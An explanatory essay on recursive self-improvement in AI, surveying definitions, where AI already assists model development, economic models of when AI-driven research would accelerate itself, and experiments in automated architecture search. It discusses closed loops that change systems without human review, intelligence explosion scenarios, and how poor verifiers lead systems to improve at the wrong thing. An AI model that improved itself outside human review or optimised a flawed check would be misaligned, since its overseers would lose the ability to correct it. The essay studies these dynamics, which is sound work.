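# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the evidence that AI helps build AI, and whether the loop favours incumbents

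## What recursive self-improvement means and where AI enters the making of a model

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which in turn help to make the next ones. It is full if it needs no human work and partial if people still do some of it. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) already practise the partial kind. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) summarises a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. One of its main findings was that the companies use their own best models to build better ones, often before the public gets access to them. People who accept this finding still disagree about how much it matters. Some see the start of a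 self-reinforcing loop, while others see a convenience comparable to switching from paper to spreadsheets.

### From Good to the present

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before any system could attempt it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the later debate is about whether a machine's ability to do the design work implies that progress would be explosively fast.

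The name came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularising it from 2001 on, and perhaps with coining it. He also coined the term "seed AI", which the LessWrong forum's reference entry *Seed AI* describes as a program that keeps rewriting its own source code, without human help, until its reasoning matches or passes ours. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of December 2008, he argued that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or accelerate very quickly, and that progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the matter as a question about returns: how much more ability does a machine gain by using its existing computing power and algorithms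 to improve itself? Data could help answer that question, at least in principle, and economists have since taken it up.

Today's loops look little like a seed AI. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and data centres rather than a single program that rewrites itself, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

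### Competing definitions

On the loosest definition, which only requires AI to contribute to its own improvement, recursive self-improvement began long ago. The online essay *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* says it "is already here", but acknowledges that its examples rely on humans to make them work and that humans slow them down. Cunningham and colleagues object that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would meet such a loose definition.

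Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a much stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that the company is "not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to Anthropic's remark that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Because the definitions differ, a report that recursive self-improvement has begun and a denial that it has can both be correct.

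Definitions in technical surveys tend to fall in between. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in later rounds of improvement. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, apply the term only where five parts of a system are all open to learning: its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), training data, objective, architecture and code. They call that vision "currently theoretical". Their table of meanings also includes metaphorical or rhetorical use, with media and industry narratives as the example.

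Cunningham and colleagues mostly set the term aside and define four narrower ones.

- A *feedback loop* exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. AI has had such loops for a long time.
- *R&D automatability* is the point at which AI could, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers and at equal cost. Companies might still employ the humans, because of regulation or slow adoption.
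- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing.
- An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict sense, is capability going to infinity in finite time.

The items on the list are worth distinguishing because one can happen without another. Fully automated research can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, although Good treated automation as sufficient for an explosion. Research can accelerate with humans still involved, provided their number need not grow. Acceleration can also be temporary. If AI speeds up only some parts of model-making, progress may quicken until the other parts hold it back. The conditions for acceleration depend on a few measurable quantities.

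### How developers make a model, and where AI can help

Making a model starts with chips and power. A developer builds or rents data centres, fills them with chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, and keeps those chips cool, powered and busy. AI can help lay out circuits, control the cooling and decide which job runs where. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists data-centre scheduling, simpler accelerator circuits and faster kernels among AlphaEvolve's results. Kernels are small, heavily used programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip.

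The next place AI enters is the training data. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large set of documents, then trains on worked examples and scored exercises. Existing models can filter the documents, write the examples (synthetic data) and grade the attempts at the exercises. Toner and colleagues report an anecdote from an employee of a frontier AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

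Researchers also choose the architecture (how the parts of the network connect) and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of data). Software can search through candidates for both. At the end of 2025, Weston and Foerster judged that efforts to have AI improve its own architecture and code were still at an early stage.

Training code spreads the computation over thousands of chips. Before a developer commits to the full run, its staff test changes in smaller experiments. Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch it for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing time. In mid-2025, AI appeared to help most with the engineers' work, especially coding. Anthropic attributes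 more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude.

Evaluation determines which changes are kept. A verifier is anything that determines whether an output is correct or better, such as a test suite, another program or a second model. Toner and colleagues report that developers now use language models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that once required people. This takes human labour out of the loop, but with a poor verifier the system gets better at the wrong thing. In the literature that Chen and colleagues surveyed, self-improvement was strongest where outputs were checked with a proof checker or by running code, and weakest where a model assessed itself.

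The remaining task is choosing a direction, which means deciding which problems deserve work, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic says that large gaps between Claude and skilled people persist here. Results from SoundnessBench, a test by Chen and colleagues, are consistent with this. The test uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions whose soundness human reviewers had already scored, and the twelve frontier models tested showed a pervasive bias towards optimism. Judging a proposal is also easier than noticing when a well-posed question is no longer worth asking, a skill for which there is no answer key.

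### Three uses of computing power

Much of the dispute over how fast the loop can run is about compute, the field's word for computing power. *Training compute* is used for the run that produces the released model, *experimental compute* for trying out ideas, and *inference compute* for running finished models, including those that assist with research.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research-and-development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% for experiments, with similar ratios for Chinese companies. An AI agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs time on the chips, so faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference compute the companies devote to research.

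Researchers also use compute to measure improvements in methods. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple illustration using GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match it at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. That figure covers one old and modest target, and they caution that a fuller account would allow for more useful abilities and for differences of scale.

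### Two measures of capability

Capability is harder to measure. Researchers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, but a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so it can rank models that have few tests in common. An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same scale.

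METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible measure called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. According to figures Anthropic cites, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of four minutes on software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours two years later. The model itself may take far less time than the person. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

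Cunningham and colleagues treat the index and the horizon as the two common measures of capability and note that both have flaws. The larger limitation here is that they measure only the finished model. A score can rise whether AI did most of the work on the new model or very little.

### Catalogues of AI improving AI

*Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), an early collection of direct examples from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, listed 39 cases by October 2023. In one, DeepMind researchers repeatedly retrained a model on data it had generated. In others, GPT-4 searched for network architectures, and a language model at Meta wrote and filtered prompts to train a stronger model. Woodside warned that the list was not exhaustive. It shows that AI was helping to improve AI in 2023, but not how much it helped, because it doesn't record the time or compute saved in each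 case.

Three years later, the literature was too large for a list of that kind. Chen and colleagues mapped 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026, 74% of them in 2026, and sorted them first by what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Typical work | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revising answers; changing its own prompts, tools and memory | 393 |
| Its parameters, through training | Learning from data, rewards or tasks it generated | 340 |
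| The evaluator | Building better judges, verifiers and grading rubrics | 318 |
| The research process | Agents that propose and run experiments; search for algorithms | 139 |
| None (theory, limits and safety) | Proofs, conditions, risk analysis | 60 |

The other axis is how much humans are involved. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment. At the other end, in a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle. One of the few closed-loop systems ran the post-training (the stage after the initial learning from text) of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention and finished 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Humans had fixed its objective and the space it could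 search.

The survey is a rough map of activity. Chen and colleagues sorted papers largely by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, and one person made corrections. They estimate that about one in seven of the 379 papers they added in a second round is off-topic. The survey also omits frontier companies' unpublished work, which probably includes the most advanced practice.

Counting papers also doesn't distinguish a better product from a better way of producing improvements. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a different team, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), coded the full text of 114 papers to see how often researchers test for a better way of producing improvements. The clean test applies an earlier and a later improvement procedure to the same starting system, on the same budget, and compares the results. Of the 26 papers that claimed a better improvement procedure, 4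 ran this test. The claim that makes self-improvement recursive, that the improvement procedure itself gets better, therefore has the least experimental support, although a missing test is not evidence that the claim is false.

### Contribution, acceleration, concentration

Three questions need separate answers: whether AI contributes to AI development, whether that contribution compounds into self-sustaining acceleration, and whether the gains concentrate among incumbents, the developers that already have a leading model and the compute, revenue and staff that go with it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. AI could double the productivity of every developer's staff once, which would make progress faster but not keep accelerating it. It could also accelerate progress everywhere without changing which developers lead, if rivals can buy or copy the same help.

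Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Mathematical models can show what acceleration would require, but not whether those requirements are met. Controlled experiments can isolate AI's contribution to a single step of making a model, and systems in use can show that such a contribution holds up outside the laboratory. Trials can measure uplift, which is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it, on the tasks chosen for the trial. Surveys can record how large workers believe their own uplift to be. Company records can show how much of a developer's work AI does, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to release. Market data can show whether the gap between leaders and followers is growing, but seldom why. Case reports can document what one developer did with an advantage on one occasion.

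## Models of when AI-assisted research would sustain its own acceleration

Whether AI-assisted research sustains its own acceleration depends on two opposing effects. Better algorithms make AI a more useful researcher, but finding them uses up the easier discoveries. Long before language models could write code, economists had a model of how discoveries become harder to find. Recent work on AI adds to that model the effect of AI becoming a better researcher.

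### Research in which ideas get harder to find

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, L for research labour, and Ȧ for the rate at which researchers add to A. Its usual form is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some duplicate each other's work. When β is above zero, each further 1% gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points to gains that come only once: researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

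Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, here 1 − β, determines how A grows if the number of researchers stops growing.

- Below 1, the growth rate of efficiency falls as efficiency rises. Progress continues but fizzles, each percentage gain taking longer than the last.
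- At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and efficiency grows exponentially.
- Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when they exclude help from AI.

### The loop through capability

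AI adds a second route from A to Ȧ. Better algorithms raise the capability, C, of the next model trained on the same compute, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a route by multiplying the elasticities along it, and then add up the routes. Efficiency accelerates by itself if

(response of Ȧ to A) + (response of Ȧ to C) × (response of C to A) > 1

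As a hypothetical example, suppose the direct response is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.25%, the sum is 0.4 + (2 × 0.25) = 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If it speeds up discovery by 0.35%, the sum is 0.4 + (2 × 0.35) = 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. AI contributes to research in both cases, and the difference between them might not be noticeable for some time.

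The condition applies only at a given moment. The elasticities can change as AI improves, so a sum that is above 1 today may not stay there next year.

### Putting numbers into the condition

To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

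(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

If efficiency has been growing steadily, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency in pre-training, the initial learning from text, triples every year. They assume that effort also triples, because staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

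They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how capability responds to training compute. Across models, the score rises by roughly 4.5 points each time compute doubles, or about 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute.

They have almost no evidence for the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability, so they solve for the value it would need for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since 1 × response × 6.5 must exceed 1, the response must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. This means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

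The speed-up over the last two years falls short of that threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift in a survey for the system card (the technical report on a new model) of Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a logarithmic rate of ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 a point, compared with the threshold of 1/6.5 = 0.154. Meeting the threshold would have taken a gain of e^(16/6.5), or roughly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

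Several of the inputs are guesses. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, so the growth of research effort is an assumption. That growth has probably sped up since coding agents arrived, given OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months. The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model from the one whose ECI score they use.

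Researchers also disagree about how fast efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at frontier scale to 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. Their formula gives very different thresholds across that range, even if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
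|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 8.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

On the highest estimate, a fourfold gain would be enough. But a fourfold uplift for staff raises research effort by less than fourfold, because effort also includes compute. One estimate puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. That is 3% a point, which is below every threshold in the table. The conclusion about the past two years therefore looks more reliable than any single number behind it. It is a weaker guide to the next two years, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI use grew from a little to a great deal, and the latest points may have added much more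 than the first.

### If AI did all the research

Earlier work avoids the missing number by assuming that AI already does all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in 2025, and both contributed to a later paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains the reasoning. With the number of chips fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI systems doubles the number of automated researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

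Estimates of the return, r, fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a return of 0.825 for chess programs, the field with the best data. Its 90% intervals run from 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and from 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The paper also finds that dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut behind the return of 1 above, probably overstates the return in computer chess by a lot. A later study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues rely on, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

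Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve under Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises with A to the power of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which software improves more than ten times as fast as it does today. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else runs short.

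The average λ in that calculation is 1.40, although the Jones model normally takes it to be at most 1. This would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The direction of the result stays the same, but its timing depends on λ as well as r.

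Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true r might be lower or higher than estimated. Historical estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may attribute gains from more chips to researchers. Most of the estimates also omit improvements made after pre-training, which could make them too low. The estimates measure a field's research labour by counting the people who publish papers in it, which could bias the result either way.

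Chan and colleagues also warn that the Jones model may not hold for a very large automated workforce, since some problems have to be solved in sequence. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell on the limits of parallel research. Economists have tested the model on research that grew by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. At roughly 500,000 tokens for a day of a researcher's work, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

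Tadepalli objects that these models treat quality and quantity as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, AI's tasks get done faster, but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

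Capability and efficiency each have their own return, with a threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. Knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

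These results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, because the loop could be too weak today and still cross the threshold later. Tadepalli's condition describes where the process would eventually lead if past rates of improvement continued and AI kept taking over more tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now.

### Inputs that could run short

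All these results could fail if AI multiplies one input to research while another stays scarce. The scarce input then limits progress, and improvements in AI speed up research less.

AI might take over coding but remain poor at choosing what to work on, leaving that work to humans. In Tadepalli's model, the remaining human work need not stop acceleration if it shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues report a similar result from Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, whose 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper models software and hardware research together. Automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion, even if some tasks resist automation.

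It is much less certain that the human share is shrinking that fast. Tadepalli infers the rate from METR's time horizon and the lengths of the 96 tasks behind it, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The method treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. Deciding to abandon a line of research might take an experienced scientist ten minutes, so the method would count that decision as something AI could do long ago, even if it is hard for other reasons.

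*Experimental compute.* A million automated researchers may produce more ideas than a company has chips to test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer whether careful thought can replace experiments from how companies respond to prices. If companies switch heavily to compute when researchers become relatively more expensive, researchers and compute are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. If companies keep using them in similar proportions, they are complements, with an elasticity below 1.

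Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the baseline analysis, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But the models being improved were also growing, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all. If the true value is zero, a software-only explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly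 implausible.

The data don't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024 went to experiments, although the two figures may define training differently. The baseline is also fragile, since its elasticity dropped to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

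The usual reply to the compute objection is that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would sustain acceleration only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, because a fixed level of skill raises the number of useful experiments only once. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, since they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the frontier run in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on extrapolation as mixed. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but some of what works at small scale may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier.

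*Training compute.* Some algorithms have their full benefit only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By contrast, the choice between two common optimisers seemed to make the same proportional difference at every scale.

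This undermines the assumption that algorithms and compute can substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues accept the point and illustrate it with an extreme case, in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With compute fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T squared. Historical progress would then be a poor guide to what research could achieve without more chips, because compute was growing four- to fivefold a year at the time.

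They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to train large models. Those researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, and an AI system working under that constraint might look for them. This is plausible, and academic laboratories with small budgets already do some of this work, but nobody has shown how much there is to find.

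*Data.* Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the internet will not have enough text to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. AI research is somewhat similar, since an agent can change a training program and see whether the model improves. Feedback in biology, by contrast, often comes from slow and costly experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering pre-training text looks like a one-time gain, while AI might help produce data for later stages of training indefinitely.

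### How long a cycle takes

The models so far treat improvement as continuous, but a better algorithm helps research only after someone has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the loop. The central quantity is a reproduction number, which works much like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes:

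R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the boost that a small gain in AI's research ability would give to later research if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, and σ is the extra difficulty that the gain adds to further progress. A value above 1 means that each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while a value below 1 means that its effects die away. This is in substance the same test that Cunningham and colleagues use, which is whether the boost from better AI exceeds the added difficulty of further progress.

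Separating χ from a shows where friction enters. A company may have excellent AI researchers and still gain little if their work fails evaluation or waits weeks for approval. The friction could also grow as AI produces more work and human review, experimental capacity and secure computing become congested. Burtsev notes that χ can be high even with many humans involved, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, so removing people is not the only remedy.

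The delay limits how fast gains can compound. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain can at most double every six months, however many chips and researchers the company adds. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold may therefore look like ordinary progress. A company that spends heavily on research can also advance quickly with R well below 1, and its progress can just as easily be mistaken for a self-sustaining loop.

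Burtsev's simulations also show that a loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. With no feedback, the simulated AI reaches a level representing broad human competence after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. Feedback that never pushes R above 1 shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. Somewhat stronger feedback pushes R above 1 for a while, though R falls back below 1 before the AI reaches the lower level, and shortens the times to 13 and 25 years. These times have no value as forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback, the position of the two levels and the difficulty of progress for illustration. No direct estimates exist for the feedback or the difficulty.

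Whether acceleration becomes an intelligence explosion in the strict sense also depends on the length of a cycle. In the standard equations, where Ȧ is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the chosen formula. If Ȧ equals A × log A, the growth rate rises for ever but A is finite at every date. Ord argues that explosive growth in the strict sense requires the length of a cycle to shrink rapidly towards zero, and that acceleration would probably end once developers could not shorten the cycle further.

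Training runs can now take three months or more, and that delay would have to shrink a lot for AI-assisted research to sustain its own acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one each time, or use more efficient methods to train models faster, but they find no direct evidence of how much either approach could reduce the delay.

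### Temporary and narrow acceleration

AI will probably help with some parts of building models much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a spurt of growth that later stalls. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to a tenth. The total falls from 100 to 55, an improvement of about 1.8 times. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would fall only to 50, a twofold improvement. After the early gains, progress would slow to the pace of the part that AI couldn't improve.

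A spurt can also end because a process is already near its limit. If a kernel uses a chip at 50% of its potential, AI can at best double its speed. Tasks that are easy to test reliably, such as making inference faster, are likely to benefit first, while a new architecture takes a lot of resources to verify. In a METR test, agents at first found ways to speed up the training of a small language model at little cost, but their gains levelled off once a run had spent a few thousand dollars. AI may start to help with the slow part before the easy gains run out, so stalling isn't inevitable. We can't tell from a few fast years whether the acceleration will last unless we have evidence on which algorithms AI is improving.

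Acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to become better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which feeds back into research, from broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could speed up while broad capability grew slowly, for example because data on other kinds of work remained scarce. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in software, games and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields.

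A narrow system might still lead to broader gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers how to learn from very little data, or to keep learning after release, while working to improve a benchmark score. This is only a possibility, but it means slow progress elsewhere in the economy would not show that the research loop had stalled.

### The loop through revenue and compute

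Holding compute fixed isolates what software alone can do, but real developers buy more compute as their models improve. A better model brings in revenue and investment, which developers spend on chips and data to make the next model better. Chips can also run experiments and automated researchers, so this spending can improve algorithms as well as expand training.

Cunningham and colleagues, building on the framework of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, include three routes in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration: the software loop, purchases of training compute and data, and purchases of research compute. Each can fall short of 1 while their sum exceeds it, so a software loop that would die out by itself could still be part of a larger system that accelerates. Purchases of training compute and data could in principle be enough even without better algorithms, if better models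 raised enough money and that money bought enough capability.

This loop already operates inside companies. Developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. The loop is harder to see in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration, partly because it needs five more elasticities and partly because it moves more slowly than software. Chips and power stations take time to build, and local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

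Developers also pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue. This lets them spend more than they earn, but it makes the loop depend on what investors expect the next model to be worth.

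## Experiments in searching for network architectures and optimisers

The software loop can run only if AI finds better algorithms. Some of the most controlled evidence on whether it can comes from experiments in which a program searches for a new network architecture or optimiser. Such a program may need to train thousands of candidates, so it works with very small models. The experiments therefore also provide evidence on how far results from small models carry over to large ones, a question that the models of acceleration left open.

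An automated search has three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can try, the search method picks which to try next, and the score ranks the results. To score a design, the program usually trains a small model with that design for a short time, then tests it on unseen data. In the early searches, people fixed all three parts. Many newer systems still have a fixed score. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), for instance, uses a language model to propose architectures but keeps the task, evaluator and metric constant.

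### Architecture search before language models

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le popularised the approach in 2016 with a neural network that proposed architectures for other networks. They trained it by reinforcement learning, so it became more likely to propose designs that had scored well. Later searches, including those behind the Evolved Transformer (2019) and Primer (2021), started from the transformer and improved it by evolution. They copied a good design, changed the copy at random and favoured the versions that scored best.

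In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, which picks designs from the search space without any strategy, was competitive with the specialised methods of the time. If random picks do nearly as well as a specialised method, most of the credit for a good result belongs to the people who designed the search space. Experiments therefore need to compare a search method with random search as well as with a human-designed baseline.

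Language models are less restricted by a predefined search space because they can write a new design directly as code. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and the search space around it, but a conventional algorithm then searches that space.

### Language models that write architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first presented as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, went further with ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. In a standard transformer, the computation needed to relate the words of a text to one another grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead carries a fixed-size memory through the text, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The difficulty is deciding what to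 keep in that memory.

In each round, a language model reads summaries of earlier designs, along with relevant entries from a library the team distilled from about 100 papers, and writes a new architecture. Other agents check the code, train a model with 20 million parameters and analyse the results for the next round. The score has three equal parts: improvement in predicting text, improvement on benchmarks, and a mark from another language model for qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. Because of that mark, a design can rank higher without performing better.

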